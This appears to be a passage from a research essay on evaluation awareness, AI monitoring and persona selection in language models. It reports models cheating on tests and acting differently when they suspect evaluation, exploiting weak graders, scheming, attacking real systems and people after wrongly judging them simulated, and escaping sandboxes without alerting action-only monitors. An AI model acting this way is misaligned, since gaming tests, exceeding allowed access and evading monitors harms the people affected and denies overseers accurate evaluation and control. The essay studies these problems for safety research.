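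The simplest such experiment adds one sentence to a prompt. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding an opening sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7%. The sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative because it took only a few days and used the sentence that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. It does show that a lower rate of cheating in tests can come from a better disposition, better recognition of tests or both.

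XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. It also reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

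UK AISI published further results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In a different test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

The 96% figure alone does not show how much the model's behaviour would differ in real use, because that also depends on how often it shows suspicion of a test in ordinary conversations. If that rate were 90%, suspicion would barely distinguish the two settings, and any caution that came with it would carry over to deployment. If the rate were only 5%, most real users would be using the model in a quite different state from the one tested.

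A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always act differently as a result. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the other test results for the effect.

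Models can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although an error had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In a separate incident during UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

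Believing in a test thus seems to make some models more careful and others more reckless, because a model that thinks its character is being tested has reason to think its conduct matters, while one that thinks it is in a simulated hacking exercise has reason to think it can't harm anything. Järviniemi and colleagues found that belief in a simulation did not fully explain Mythos 5's attacks, because it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

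### Watching models in use

If a model's goals depend partly on contexts that no test has covered, developers need to notice a bad goal when it appears. They often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December results, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

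In one of these experiments, models tried to escape from weakly protected simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs, while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

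Reading the model's reasoning as well would help only if it remains informative. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that selects a harmful goal in a rare context may therefore need to write less about it before acting. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for harmful actions that are hard to conceal or require long reasoning.

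### How far developers can narrow the range

Developers choose part of every context. They can describe the persona they want in a system prompt, and a product with a narrow purpose will receive fewer kinds of request than a general assistant. But users can deliberately add lines that favor a rival persona. If the selection rule were exactly Bayesian, five such lines, each three times as likely under the rival, would more than cancel the effect of a system prompt that made the intended persona 100 times as probable relative to that rival, since 3⁵ is 243.

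The effect of a system prompt also depends on what the model learned to associate with it during training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, system prompts describing a direct and honest assistant or a truth-seeking AI led to misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Developers therefore can't judge a system prompt by its wording alone and have to test it on the model they plan to deploy.

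Training can make some behaviour consistent across very different contexts. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a set of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat format and no Assistant in the text. The model changed the subject every time. Pretraining alone would be unlikely to produce this, because the most likely next line is another instruction. The finished model therefore has a nearly fixed disposition on this subject, which contradicts the idea that training leaves every goal to the context.

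Developers have tried to extend such consistency to honesty. According to the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules before acting reduced scheming about 30-fold. The models also became more aware of their situation during this training, so scheming may have fallen partly because they recognised tests. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Peralice's result suggests that Fable 5.2 had not fully achieved this. The model cheated much less than its predecessors when the opportunity was obvious, but it still exploited the flaws of a weak grader on an ordinary programming task.

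Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, particularly stories that show traits rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown. This would change the range of personas the model learns, so that fewer contexts select a bad one.

It is less clear how long such a change would last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning in unfamiliar situations, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The documents contained far more text, which may explain part of the difference. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. A developer who tested for compassion only before that last stage would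 have misjudged the model that users received.
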